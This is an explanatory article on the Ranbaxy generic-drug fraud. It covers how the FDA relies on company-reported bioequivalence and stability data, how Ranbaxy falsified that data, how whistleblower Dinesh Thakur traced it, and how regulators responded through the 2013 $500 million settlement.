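# Ranbaxy, Dinesh Thakur and regulators' reliance on company-reported safety data

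## What a drug regulator checks and what it takes from the company

Ranbaxy Laboratories, once India's largest drugmaker, sold generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of brand-name medicines. In 2005 Dinesh Thakur, a former manager who had traced false test data while working there, reported it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs can be sold in the United States. On May 13, 2013, a subsidiary, Ranbaxy USA, pleaded guilty to felony charges over adulterated drugs from two Indian factories, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013), a notice from the US health department's inspector general, lists a criminal fine and forfeiture totaling $150 million and a civil settlement of $350 million.

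The FDA approves a generic drug based on tests that the company runs, or pays a laboratory to run, and then reports to the agency. US officials have been open about this reliance on self-reporting. When the government took Ranbaxy to court in January 2012, the US Attorney for Maryland, Rod Rosenstein, said that consumers rely on the FDA and that the FDA relies on manufacturers to "provide truthful information" (Department of Justice, *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*).

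To sell a copy of a drug, a company files an abbreviated new drug application (ANDA). The application is short because the original's maker has already shown in trials that the active ingredient is safe and works. *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009), a review by FDA staff, states the underlying assumption that two products will have the same effect if they are bioequivalent, meaning that they deliver the same ingredient into the blood at the same rate and to the same extent. The applicant must show that its product contains the same amount of the same ingredient in the same form, is bioequivalent to the original, and has an adequate label. It must also show that the factory follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally required controls and records for making drugs. A drug made without those controls counts as adulterated even if it tests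 well.

### From the first batches to the blood test

The company first makes exhibit batches, production runs meant to show that it can make the drug at scale as well as in a laboratory. The FDA requires three, according to *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), an investigation for *Fortune* magazine. Tablets from these batches are used in the later tests. Workers sign or initial the manufacturing steps in a batch record, which the company submits. A reviewer in the United States can see whether the record is complete, but only a visit to the factory is likely to settle whether the batch was as large as stated or whether the people who signed were in the building that day.

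The company then runs or commissions a bioequivalence test. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the usual design, a crossover. Healthy volunteers take one dose of the copy and one of the original, in random order, with enough time between them for the first dose to clear. Staff draw 12 to 18 blood samples per person after each dose and measure the drug's concentration in them. Two numbers summarise the curve of concentration over time: the peak, which stands in for the rate of absorption, and the area under the curve, which measures how much of the drug reached the blood in total.

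For each number, the analyst takes logarithms, averages them separately for the copy and the original, and converts the difference between the averages back into a ratio. The 90% confidence interval around that ratio, roughly the range of true values consistent with the data, must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. Both limits come from a judgement by FDA medical experts that for most drugs a 20% difference in blood concentration does not matter clinically. The copy may therefore not fall more than 20% below the original, nor the original more than 20% below the copy. The second condition limits the ratio of copy to original to 1 divided by 0.8, or 125%.

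An invented example shows how strict this is. Suppose 24 volunteers take both products, the copy's total exposure averages 95% of the original's, and each person's readings typically vary by about 20% from dose to dose. The confidence interval then runs from about 86% to 105%, and the copy passes on that measure. If the copy averaged 87%, the interval would run from about 79% to 96% and the copy would fail, even though 87% is well inside the limits.

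In practice, approved copies differ from the original drug much less than the limits allow. Davit and colleagues reviewed 2,070 studies behind approvals from 1996 to 2007 and found average differences of 4.35% in peak concentration and 3.56% in total exposure. These results are reassuring about the statistical standard but are weaker evidence about the drugs themselves, because the sample included only studies that had passed and the applicants supplied the measurements.

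Even a very good copy does not match the original's curve exactly. The same person absorbs the same tablet a little differently on different days, blood samples show the curve only at intervals, and laboratory measurements have some error. Two batches of one drug from the same factory also differ slightly, as Eban notes, and a copy made by another company with a different formula should differ more. Averages over many volunteers can come very close to 100%, but identical curves are a reason to ask for the raw data, the original laboratory records from which the submitted figures are supposed to come.

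The applicant sends the FDA the drug concentration for each volunteer at each time point, not just a summary. In the studies that Davit and colleagues reviewed, FDA scientists did the statistical calculations themselves. This catches arithmetic errors and a statistical method chosen to favor the product, but not an invented concentration or a real one measured after a volunteer swallowed the wrong product.

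The agency has a physical check for that last possibility. The laboratory that runs the study must keep samples of both the copy and the original for five years, and FDA's *Retention Samples* states that the agency "may" analyse them to see whether the results are reliable. The check is optional, and it works only if the samples kept are of the same drug the volunteers took. For that reason, FDA guidance is that the company should not pick out the reserve samples itself before shipping the drug to the laboratory.

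A company could also withhold unfavorable results without falsifying anything. Until July 2009, the rules did not require applicants to submit every bioequivalence study they had run, so a company could test one formulation several times and submit only the study that passed. The FDA conceded in *Requirements for Submission of Bioequivalence Data* (2009), the rule that closed this gap, that it was "generally unaware" of the unsubmitted studies. It added that it knew of no harm to patients from the products involved, but it was poorly placed to know because it had rarely seen those studies.

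### Stability, inspection and approval

A stability test shows how long a drug keeps its strength and purity, and so supports the expiry date on the package. The company stores samples in chambers at a fixed temperature and humidity, takes some out at set intervals, such as 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and analyses them. Accelerated studies use harsher conditions to make the drug deteriorate faster.

The FDA receives a report giving the date and result of each test, which the company's employees have prepared, checked and approved. The logbooks showing when a sample left its chamber, and where it was kept until someone tested it, stay at the plant. A reviewer can notice a result outside the permitted range or a missing interval, but can't tell from the report alone that a plausible date is false. In a letter to Ranbaxy, the FDA (2009) listed stability reports with wrong test dates and undisclosed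 storage in refrigerators, which an inspection and the company's later corrections had revealed.

The FDA compares the submission with the raw data mainly through the preapproval inspection. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the system in *Drug Safety* (2010). Investigators visit a factory named in an application to verify that the data are accurate and authentic, and to judge whether the plant can make the product under GMP. The FDA "may" make this visit but does not have to. Its decision depends partly on the plant's compliance history, so a good record can reduce the chance of the one visit that would test whether the record is deserved. A separate GMP inspection looks at systems across the whole plant, such as laboratory controls and packaging, and can cover many drugs without examining any single application in depth.

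The FDA then approves or refuses the drug. It bases that decision mainly on the data in the application, according to its *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). After approval, the company files annual reports with further stability results and any new bioequivalence studies, which are rare because they cost money and the company seldom needs one. The FDA can analyse samples of drugs on the market and inspect again. Otherwise, much of what it learns about how the product is ageing comes from the company that supplied the original data.

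### Why it pays to be first

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 created this route to approval. Under the act, the first company to challenge a brand-name drug's patent through an ANDA gets six months without competition from other generic companies if its challenge succeeds. Eban reports that a company could charge up to 80% of the brand-name price during that period, and that the price fell to about 5% once other generics entered the market. Executives of generic companies camped in the FDA's parking lot to file first. Ranbaxy took in $600 million in six months from its copy of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, launched in November 2011.

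The prize depends on the filing date, and honest testing involves delays that more money cannot remove. A six-month stability test takes six months, and a failed bioequivalence study can mean a new formulation, new batches and another group of volunteers, while a rival files. A company saves that time if it skips the exhibit batches, or tests a small laboratory batch and describes it as a large one. Former Ranbaxy employees told Eban that the company sometimes did so. Other companies have the same incentive. In Citeline's *Top FDA Compliance Official Notes 'Revival' Of Data Integrity Fraud*, Thomas Cosgrove, an FDA official in charge of manufacturing quality, linked a "revival" of data fraud to the rush to file first.

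### The scandal of the 1980s

Cosgrove used the word "revival" because it had happened before. In July 1988 a House subcommittee began investigating generic drug companies and the FDA staff who dealt with them. By July 1991 it had found that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. In the best-known case, a firm called Bolar could not get its copy of the blood-pressure drug Dyazide to pass. It filled its own capsule shells with powder from the brand-name capsules and tested the original against itself, according to Lachman Consultants' *New Compliance Policy on Retention of BA/BE Samples* (2020). Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014) reports that investigators elsewhere found secret manufacturing rooms behind false walls in factories.

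Several of the safeguards already described date from this episode. The FDA introduced the requirement to keep samples in 1990 and made it final in 1993, with substitutions like Bolar's in mind. Eban writes that the scandal also led to the three large exhibit batches, bioequivalence testing by an independent company, and inspection before approval. However, GAO's later account shows that inspection remained at the FDA's discretion.

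The FDA wrote the Application Integrity Policy (AIP) in 1991 for companies already under suspicion. When a pattern of wrongdoing raises a significant question about a company's data, the agency ordinarily stops the scientific review of the affected applications until it has established whether the data are reliable. If it finds fraud, it will normally refuse the application or move to withdraw the approval. The company must then file a new application rather than replace the data in the old one, and the chief executive or another top official must certify that the new application is truthful. The company is also expected to hire outside consultants for an internal review, and they must send their reports to the FDA and the company at the same time.

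Industry critics objected that the policy could freeze applications in which nobody had found anything wrong. The FDA replied in its September 1991 notice of the policy that when it had found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, further investigation had usually found more in others. It also declined to require proof of intent, reasoning that careless data are unreliable too. But the FDA applies the AIP only after something has made it suspect a firm's data. It applied the policy to one of Ranbaxy's plants in 2009, more than three years after Thakur first wrote to the agency.

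All of these measures made fraud harder, but regulators still needed the company's records to be truthful. An independent laboratory, for example, tests whichever tablets the company sends it. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generics office for ten years and co-wrote the 2009 review of bioequivalence studies, said in December 2009 that the system "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant" and that without it, as Eban quotes him, "the whole house of cards will fall down".

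### Inspections abroad and at home before 2013

How far an inspection could make up for that dependence varied with where the factory stood. US law then required the FDA to inspect domestic plants every two years and set no interval for foreign ones. GAO counted the results for fiscal year 2009:

| Fiscal year 2009 | United States | All foreign countries | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants on the FDA's list | 2,498 | 3,765 | 502 |
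| Inspections | 1,015 | 424 | 59 |
| Inspections as a share of plants | about 40% | 11% | about 12% |
| Plants perhaps never inspected | 10% | 64% | 64% |
| Inspections with a preapproval part | 18% | 83% | 85% |

These figures are old, but they were already an improvement on 2008, when GAO estimated that the FDA might inspect about 8% of foreign plants in a given year. The fourth row includes "perhaps" because the list contained some plants that had closed or had never shipped anything to the United States, and because the FDA's database may have lost some inspections from before 2000.

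The last row is the most relevant to self-reporting. Investigators went abroad mainly because a new application named a factory, and they usually carried out a general GMP inspection on the same visit. Inspections solely to check how a plant was producing drugs already on the American market made up 17% of the foreign total, compared with 82% of the domestic total. A foreign company could therefore expect scrutiny around the time it applied, but not much afterwards unless it filed something new from that plant. At the 2009 pace, the FDA would have needed about eight and a half years to visit every Indian plant on its list once.

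Eban reports that domestic inspections came unannounced and could last up to six weeks, while foreign ones were announced weeks ahead and could be over in less than a week. Some of this was outside the FDA's control, since it needed the foreign government's permission to inspect. The advance notice was probably a more serious handicap than the short visits, because it gave the company time to rewrite its original records before an investigator could compare them with the submitted figures.

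## How Ranbaxy's test data were falsified and how Thakur traced it

A company could compare its submitted figures with its original records at any time, which an FDA investigator could seldom do. In August 2004, Rajinder Kumar, who had joined Ranbaxy two months earlier as head of research and development, asked Dinesh Thakur to make this comparison for every product in every market.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had recently inspected Vimta Laboratories, an Indian contractor that ran bioequivalence tests on Ranbaxy's HIV drugs. Its inspector found that graphs from different patients were identical. Many of the patients did not seem to exist, according to an extract in The Week from Eban's later book *Bottle of Lies*, and nothing showed that Ranbaxy had monitored the work. Vimta's technical director told Eban that Vimta had carried out the studies as required, and that Ranbaxy had sent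 them to foreign regulators without Vimta's knowledge. Ranbaxy's director of bioequivalence studies told Kumar that the problems went beyond Vimta and beyond HIV drugs.

Thakur drew a grid on a whiteboard, with regions on one axis and, on the other, questions about which products were on sale, when Ranbaxy had registered them, which factory made them, and where the application and its supporting data were. Each of his six project managers took a region and compared the raw data with what Ranbaxy had told regulators there. ThePrint's *How Ranbaxy faked manufacturing data for all drugs not only in India*, another extract from the book, explains that nobody had done this before because separate groups developed products for different regions and almost never shared information.

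Thakur himself first visited a regulatory official at Ranbaxy. By Thakur's account, the official told him that the company took its greatest liberties where regulation was weakest, and that management knew. The official disputes this and told Eban that management ordered the review because it did not know. The official's assistant guessed on the spot that 50% to 60% of US applications contained data that did not match the company's files, with a similar share in Europe and 100% in India. A mismatch can be anything from a copying error to an invented study. Still, the guesses conflict with the official's assurance that Ranbaxy avoided blatant risks in the United States and Europe, and the company's own audit later found thousands of errors in its US filings.

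After ten days the team had found enough for Kumar to send a four-page report to the chief executive, Brian Tempest. Of 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight. It had tested the others partly or not at all, and had filed false data for them. Kumar wrote that most products filed in Brazil, Mexico, Russia, Vietnam and several other markets relied on data that did not exist or that came from different products and countries. For its HIV drugs, Ranbaxy had blended ingredients that failed purity tests with good ones until the mixture passed. Kumar added in his covering email that some of these problems seemed to have been apparent for over a year.

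### The Self-Assessment Report

Thakur then prepared 24 slides for Kumar to show to members of the board's science committee. The slides are titled *Risk Management for ANDA Portfolio* (2005), but inside Ranbaxy they became known as the Self-Assessment Report. The surviving copy is dated about a year after the presentation, but the slides forecast lower revenue for 2005 and 2006, which fits a text written in late 2004.

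According to the slides, more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had what Thakur called "elements of data that were fabricated to support business needs". A product could be counted for a single false stability study or for an entirely fabricated application. The slides covered HIV drugs, including those for the WHO and for PEPFAR, the US program that pays for HIV treatment abroad, as well as Brazil, Mexico, certain European products, and much of Africa, Asia and the Middle East. They did not yet cover the ordinary generics that Ranbaxy sold to Americans.

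Kumar proposed to repeat the suspect tests, tell regulators, and withdraw products that were under review or not yet launched. Eban writes that Kumar wanted every compromised drug off the market, but for drugs already on sale, the slides propose only a strategy agreed with each regulator. In Vietnam, Venezuela and Sri Lanka, waiting for genuine data would have delayed launches by about two years.

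According to Eban, only one director seemed surprised by the findings. Kumar had said he would leave unless he received full authority to fix the problems, and he resigned within two days. He later confirmed Eban's account of the meeting in *Fortune* and said the chief executive and the board had not supported him. Eban also writes in her book that Tempest ordered the destruction of every copy of the slides and of the laptop that held them. Tempest declined to discuss the matter with her.

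Thakur had now lost his protector. Three months after the presentation, internal auditors arrived in his department and stayed for ten weeks. In April 2005 the company accused him of viewing pornographic websites at work. He denies it and says that when he resigned on April 24, he gave Ranbaxy evidence that its IT staff had planted his computer's address in the records. Dey reports in *Search for remedies*, however, that Ranbaxy fired him over the websites.

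The date of the presentation is uncertain. The book gives October 14, 2004. Subramanian reports in *Ranbaxy's directors did not hear the whistle* that Thakur spoke of two presentations, one to a closed-door board meeting in Thailand in September and one to the science committee on December 21. Ranbaxy's annual report lists the December meeting but no board meeting in September, and attributes Kumar's departure to "unforeseen personal problems". Eban's statement that Kumar had been at Ranbaxy for less than four months fits October better than December.

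Malvinder Singh, who ran the pharmaceuticals business in 2004 and later became chief executive, told Dey in 2013 that no board meeting had taken place in Thailand and that Kumar had prepared no report. Another long-serving director said he knew of no presentation.

A later arbitration makes that position hard to maintain. In 2008 Singh and his family agreed to sell their stake in Ranbaxy to the Japanese drugmaker Daiichi Sankyo, which later accused them of hiding the report. According to the Delhi High Court's judgment in *Daiichi Sankyo Company Limited vs Malvinder Mohan Singh And Ors* (Nath, 2018), two of three arbitrators in Singapore found in April 2016 that, beyond reasonable doubt, Singh had known of the report during the negotiations and he and two associates had deliberately concealed it. They awarded Daiichi about 25.6 billion rupees, plus interest and costs. According to Business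 Standard's *Ranbaxy-Daiichi affair*, the award also placed Singh at the 2004 committee meeting where Kumar presented the report.

The third arbitrator dissented, reasoning that Ranbaxy's regulatory troubles were public and that Daiichi's advisers had warned it about them. Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to set the award aside, according to LatestLaws' *Singapore Court of Appeals rejects Singh Brothers' plea challenging Arbitral Award* (2020).

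In the Delhi case, the sellers' lawyer no longer denied that the report existed. He called it "error ridden" and said that it did not relate to the United States and that Ranbaxy had corrected the problems by 2008. He was mostly right about the United States, apart from the PEPFAR drugs. The arbitrators had to decide whether the sellers had misled a buyer, not whether each of 200 products had false data. Their award is therefore strong evidence that the report existed and that Singh knew of it, but weaker evidence for any particular figure in it.

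### The techniques and the traces they leave

The crudest method was to invent results. Laboratories commonly measure a drug's strength and purity with an instrument that separates a sample into its components and produces a chromatogram, a graph with a peak for each component. According to Thakur's slides, the chromatograms behind some of the HIV drug filings did not exist, and others had been fabricated for certain European products. Ranbaxy also made up the stability data that Vietnam, Venezuela and Sri Lanka required for a drug's whole shelf life. A reviewer cannot tell from the application alone that a chromatogram is missing, but would soon find out by asking for it.

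Such requests began to reach Ranbaxy in 2005, and Eban obtained emails in which executives discussed how to respond. The head of the stability group at the Dewas factory wrote of 22 high-priority products: "Data is not available for any of the products". The U.S. government's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2012) describes at least 19 instances at the same factory, across at least five US applications, in which Ranbaxy had submitted stability results for dates when it had no samples to test.

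Borrowed data are harder to detect. If a company takes results from one market and submits them in another, the measurements are real, vary as real measurements do, and have chromatograms to support them, but they come from a different product's formula, factory or batch. A regulator that sees only its own country's application has little to compare it with. Thakur's team could compare applications from many countries, which is probably why it found so much borrowed data so quickly.

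Ranbaxy also passed off small batches as large ones. According to the slides, the registration papers for one HIV drug gave the size of the stability batch as "20K" when the real size was "2K". Small research batches are easier to control, so a good result from one does not show that the factory can repeat it at scale. A batch ten times as large uses ten times the ingredients, so the stockroom's records should show whether that much was taken out.

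Company scientists told Thakur's staff that they had orders to test the brand-name drug in place of Ranbaxy's copy in some bioequivalence studies. Bolar had done the same in the 1980s. The reserve samples could expose such a switch only if they were genuine. Purchases of the brand-name drug are another possible sign, although generic companies also buy it for legitimate comparisons. Eban found that 17 executives from the New Jersey office carried undeclared drugs through Indian customs in 2007 and 2008. Some former employees suspected that the drugs were for substitution, but Eban could not establish what Ranbaxy did with them.

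Kathy Spreen, who joined Ranbaxy's US office in May 2004 after 15 years at Wyeth and AstraZeneca, noticed the problem from the results alone. While preparing slides on Riomet, the company's version of the diabetes drug metformin, she saw that its blood concentration curve appeared to match the original's perfectly. She was impressed at first, but about a month later she found the same match for Sotret, an acne drug, and concluded that the data were "probably made up".

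Spreen could not tell from the curves how the match had been produced. Even repeat tests of the original drug would not match perfectly, so the overlap suggests invented or copied numbers at least as much as a switched tablet. She asked her Indian colleagues for the underlying data. They promised to send it, then told her it was a "mess", and never sent it. Their failure to produce it is stronger evidence than the curves. Spreen resigned in June 2005.

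Ranbaxy backdated stability tests in particular, reporting results for 3, 6 and 9 months that its laboratory had obtained on one day or within a few days. If the samples had all stayed in the same chamber until then, they were the same age, so their results would stay flat across the reported months instead of declining as an aging drug's should. The laboratory's own records of when it ran each test can also contradict the reported dates. The government's complaint cited 110 instances at Dewas, in at least 15 US applications, in which Ranbaxy had not tested samples at the reported times. For at least 89 batches, it tested samples between one and eighteen months late.

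In March 2008, FDA investigators at Batamandi, a unit of the Paonta Sahib factory, found that employees who had signed or initialed manufacturing steps for exhibit batches were not in the building on those dates. Factories usually have other records of who came to work, which can expose a false signature unless the forger changes them too. Thakur's team also heard that staff had left a backdated operating procedure overnight in a "steam room" to make the paper look old.

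### The samples in the refrigerators

The most detailed figures on Ranbaxy's US filings are in the FDA's February 2009 letter about Paonta Sahib. FDA investigators who visited in February 2006 found hundreds of stability samples in refrigerators, although the applications specified warmer storage. Ranbaxy counted 239 samples that it was using for US applications. In a later list of 67, it estimated that samples had been refrigerated for between 2 and 201 days, because no documents clearly showed how long they had been stored.

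Ranbaxy and a consultant it had hired then audited the data, and the company's lawyers sent the results to the FDA in July 2007. The FDA letter repeats these counts:

| What the company's audit covered | What it found |
|---|---|
| 129 of the 239 refrigerated samples, with 171 test reports | Wrong test dates in all 171 reports; 122 instances of values that did not match the raw data |
| 15 approved US applications | 1,676 errors in test dates, packaging and results |
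| Pending US applications (number redacted) | 2,257 errors in test dates; 1,385 entries with wrong results |

The remaining 110 refrigerated samples came from studies that Ranbaxy had discontinued. The audit also reported that all 129 samples it checked were within specification, which suggests that the drugs were sound even though the records were false.

That conclusion calls for caution because the same company supplied both the original data and the corrections, and the corrections did not always agree with each other. In July 2007, Ranbaxy sent reports on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, that disclosed refrigeration for up to 116 days. The reports it sent in November for the same batches omitted the refrigeration, and some dates and results differed. Three employees had prepared, checked and approved each set. In another application, the original report gave a passing result for an impurity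 that exceeded the limit according to the corrected data. Ranbaxy told the FDA that the corrections did not affect its earlier conclusions about stability, but it withdrew the package type concerned.

A passing result also means less if the sample has been kept cold. Suppose a hypothetical drug starts at 100% of its labeled strength and loses 0.5 percentage points a month at room temperature, but a tenth of that in a refrigerator. After nine months at room temperature, or about 274 days, it should be at 95.5%. If the sample instead spent 201 of those days in the refrigerator, it would lose about 1.2 points in the 73 warm days and 0.3 in the cold ones, so the laboratory would measure about 98.5%.

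The gap widens when the company projects the result forward to set an expiry date. At the true rate, the drug falls below a 90% limit after 20 months and reaches 88% at 24 months. At the rate suggested by the refrigerated sample, it would still be at about 96% at 24 months, and the company could claim a two-year shelf life.

But suppose instead that the sample stayed in its chamber for the full nine months and then spent 201 days in the refrigerator before being tested. It would measure about 95.2%, close to the correct figure. How far the result is off depends on when the sample left the chamber, which a logbook should record. At Paonta Sahib, the logbooks did not record which samples were in the refrigerator or how long they had been there. This example is hypothetical and does not describe any known sample.

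### Admissions, findings and allegations

In its plea of May 2013, Ranbaxy USA admitted to three kinds of crime. *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, a law firm's summary by Florence, Luce and colleagues, divides them into seven counts. Four concerned false statements about stability test dates in annual reports, filed in 2006 and 2007, for four antibiotics from Dewas. The company also acknowledged that it had kept samples in a refrigerator at 4°C without telling the FDA, and that in 2003 and 2005 outside consultants had identified problems with its manufacturing and stability testing.

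Two more counts concerned late reports of failed batches. A company must tell the FDA within three working days when it learns that a drug on the market does not meet its specifications. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* reports that Ranbaxy knew in January 2003 that a batch of Sotret had failed a stability test for how the drug dissolves, but kept distributing it in the United States for another 13 months. In the summer of 2007, Ranbaxy learned that batches of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, were outside their specifications and would not last their expected shelf life, but it did not notify the FDA until October.

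The last count covered adulterated batches of Sotret, gabapentin and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, made at Paonta Sahib in 2005 and 2006. A drug can be adulterated without being defective, so the failed tests of Sotret and gabapentin are better evidence that the drugs themselves had problems.

The FDA's findings cover more than Ranbaxy's guilty plea. They include signatures of employees who were absent, stability results without samples, and a "pattern and practice" of untrue statements in applications with data from Paonta Sahib. The findings are strong evidence because the agency based them on inspections and Ranbaxy's own corrections, but they are not admissions by the company.

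Thakur's wider claims remain allegations. His lawsuit alleged that senior managers in India and the United States knew of and approved HIV drug applications with false or missing data. The civil settlement ended that suit without any finding of liability beyond the conduct in the plea, and Malvinder Singh has denied the falsification. Some of the claims have stronger evidence than others. The Brazilian figures come from a report that the head of research sent to the chief executive at the time, and a WHO inspector found the identical patient results at Vimta independently of Thakur. The claim that Ranbaxy tested brand-name drugs in place of its own relies on accounts from former employees and on what scientists told Thakur's staff.

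## How the FDA confirmed the fraud, what it did and what has changed since

On August 15, 2005, four months after he left Ranbaxy, Thakur wrote under a pseudonym to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil and to the WHO. He posed as a company scientist, wrote in broken English, and claimed that Ranbaxy was forcing him to falsify data. When nobody replied, he wrote to the FDA's commissioner, Lester Crawford, and got an answer from Edwin Rivera-Martinez, who was responsible for investigations and preapproval compliance in the agency's drug center. They arranged a conference call, and ten days after it the FDA announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy HIV drug for children. Eban reports that Rivera-Martinez told Thakur the approval predated his contact and that only proof of fraud could reverse it.

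Thakur did not know that the FDA had found him credible. In October 2005, Rivera-Martinez's division requested high-priority inspections of the plants at Dewas and Paonta Sahib. In a memo, it advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they asked for them, because the informant had said that Ranbaxy fabricated records overnight. The FDA then gave the company almost three months' notice, as was its usual practice abroad. In January 2006, Thakur passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers were "camped out" at both plants, producing documents that the inspectors might request.

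The inspectors reached Paonta Sahib on February 20, 2006, and stayed for five days. The FDA had found nothing wrong there in December 2004, but this time it found the refrigerated stability samples and learned that staff routinely discarded raw data, as a written procedure allowed. The agency's own tests showed that Sotret broke down long before its expiry date. Ranbaxy had had months to prepare, so the inspectors probably found more than in 2004 because Thakur had told them what to look for.

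### What each measure stopped

The FDA and the Justice Department took the following steps over the next seven years. A warning letter is a formal notice of violations. An import alert allows the FDA to refuse products from a named factory at the border.

| Date | Measure | What it stopped | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | Warning letter on Paonta Sahib | New approvals of drugs made there | Drugs already approved; applications from other plants |
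| September 2008 | Import alert on Dewas and Paonta Sahib | Shipments of 30 products | The same products already in American pharmacies |
| February 2009 | AIP at Paonta Sahib | Review of applications that relied on the plant's data | Applications and products from other plants |
| January 2012 | Consent decree | Production for the US market at several plants until they met US standards | Generic Lipitor, made at a US plant |
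| May 2013 | Guilty plea and settlement | No product | Ranbaxy's remaining US business |

Most of the dispute over the FDA's speed concerns the 27 months between the warning letter and the import alert. Ranbaxy resisted at first, telling the FDA that it had "never thrown away or ignored" any data and blaming the agency's test method for the poor Sotret results. In November 2006, Malvinder Singh, by then chief executive, led a delegation to FDA headquarters to get the hold on new applications lifted. Officials refused and asked to see audits by Ranbaxy's consultant, Parexel, but the company said the audits were confidential.

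On February 14, 2007, FDA criminal investigators searched Ranbaxy's US headquarters in Princeton and took its computers. In April, Thakur filed a qui tam suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and receives a share of any money recovered. He told Eban that until he found a lawyer that spring, he "had no idea what a whistleblower was". If so, he wasn't seeking a reward when he first wrote to the FDA.

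The government did not go to court to obtain the Parexel audits until July 2008, when a congressional committee was already investigating the FDA's conduct. The import alert followed in September and barred 30 products, 11 of which the FDA had approved after Thakur first contacted it.

The consent decree was the broadest of these measures. A consent decree is a court order that both sides agree to, and breaching it is contempt of court. According to the Department of Justice, Ranbaxy had to hire an outside expert to audit applications containing data from the affected plants, withdraw any that contained false data, and set up an office of data reliability. Ranbaxy also gave up six months of exclusive sales for three pending generics, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013), a commentary by lawyers at Skadden. Negotiations were slow. The FDA had sent Ranbaxy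 a first draft in August 2010.

### Was the FDA too slow?

David Nelson, a senior investigator for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had exposed the generics scandal of the 1980s. He called the FDA as soon as he heard about the 2007 search. By his account, an assistant commissioner assured him that it had nothing to do with drug quality, so he dropped the matter. The government's court filing in July 2008 showed that it did, and Nelson concluded that the agency had "deceived the committee". He argued that under its own rules the FDA should have made Ranbaxy recall every drug and resubmit every application. His team asked eight inspectors who had gone to India whether they would take a Ranbaxy drug, and he says none would.

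Thakur had complained much earlier, nine months after he first contacted the FDA, by which time he had watched Ranbaxy receive six new approvals. The FDA agent handling his case replied that proving even half of his claims would bring down the company, and that "to lose on a technicality would be a crime in itself".

The FDA told Eban that it had acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time. The need for proof is a good explanation for the delay in the first year, when the agency had one informant and had to send people to India to check what he said. That explanation is weaker after July 2007, when Ranbaxy's lawyers sent the FDA an audit listing thousands of errors in the company's US filings. The FDA imposed the import alert 14 months later and the AIP 19 months later. The AIP, unlike a criminal case, needs no proof of intent. Prosecutors may have wanted to protect their evidence,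 but the FDA could have suspended reviews without waiting for them.

Andrew von Eschenbach, the FDA commissioner in 2008, gave another reason for leaving the drugs on sale: the agency had tested close to 100 samples, and they met their specifications. Eban points out that Sotret was an exception. The results were fair evidence that most of the drugs were not dangerous when tested, but they could not make up for Ranbaxy's false stability data, because a tablet that passes today may still fail before its expiry date.

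Ranbaxy's conduct also suggests that the pressure had not changed its habits. In October 2008, after promising the FDA full transparency in retesting Sotret, the company bought 12 boxes of a competitor's version without reporting the purchase, and employees carried them to India in a suitcase. A company lawyer reported this to senior US executives, who told him to drop it. Eban could not establish what Ranbaxy did with the drug. Soon afterward the company submitted new data on Sotret, which the FDA accepted, but within a year Ranbaxy had to start recalling Sotret again because the drug was breaking down too fast.

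### The approval of generic Lipitor

In November 2011, two months before the consent decree, the FDA approved Ranbaxy's copy of Lipitor and let the company keep its period of exclusive sales. An FDA spokesman told Eban that the agency must judge applications on a "facility-specific basis" and that the data problems had occurred at other plants.

That was true when the FDA approved the drug. But Ranbaxy had originally applied to make it at an Indian plant that the FDA later blacklisted, and the agency allowed it to move production to a US plant that was not under investigation. The move dealt with concerns about conditions at the Indian plant, but did less to address doubts about whether the company reported its results honestly, since Ranbaxy was still the applicant. The FDA had looked beyond single plants in December 2009. After finding problems at a Ranbaxy factory in New York State, it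 wrote that the company's "global corrections" had been inadequate.

The law probably also left the FDA a choice. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in June 2025 that the law does not prevent the agency from refusing generic drug applications from companies with poor records. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug center for more than two decades, told its reporters that the agency knew which factories performed badly but feared lawsuits from companies it blocked. Fear of lawsuits is a more convincing explanation than a legal duty to ignore a company's record, though Woodcock was speaking about generic drug makers as a whole, not about Lipitor.

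A year after the approval, Ranbaxy recalled millions of the pills because some contained tiny glass particles. The FDA let it resume sales in March 2013 and said the approval process had not caused the problem. Glass in tablets is a manufacturing fault, so the recall shows that moving to a plant that had not been investigated did not guarantee quality, not that the application was false.

### The $500 million

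Law360 gives the full breakdown of the settlement:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $130 million |
| Criminal forfeiture | $20 million |
| Civil settlement, federal share | $231.8 million |
| Civil settlement, states' share | $118.2 million |
| **Total** | **$500 million** |

Thakur received about $48.6 million, which was 21% of the $231.8 million federal share. His lawyers, Stein Mitchell (2013), announced that he would also receive 21% of what the participating states recovered. That would add almost $25 million if the percentage applied to the states' entire share.

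The civil claim was that government health programs had paid for drugs that differed from their specifications or from the approved formula. The Skadden lawyers doubted that this approach should extend to less serious cases. They argued that GMP rules leave room for reasonable disagreement, and that many violations do not affect the drug the government pays for. If courts accept that argument, an employee who reports careless manufacturing is less likely to receive a reward than one who reports fraud.

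The government charged no current or former executive. Ranbaxy's managing director and two other senior managers were parties to the consent decree, so it applied to them too, but it did not punish them for past conduct.

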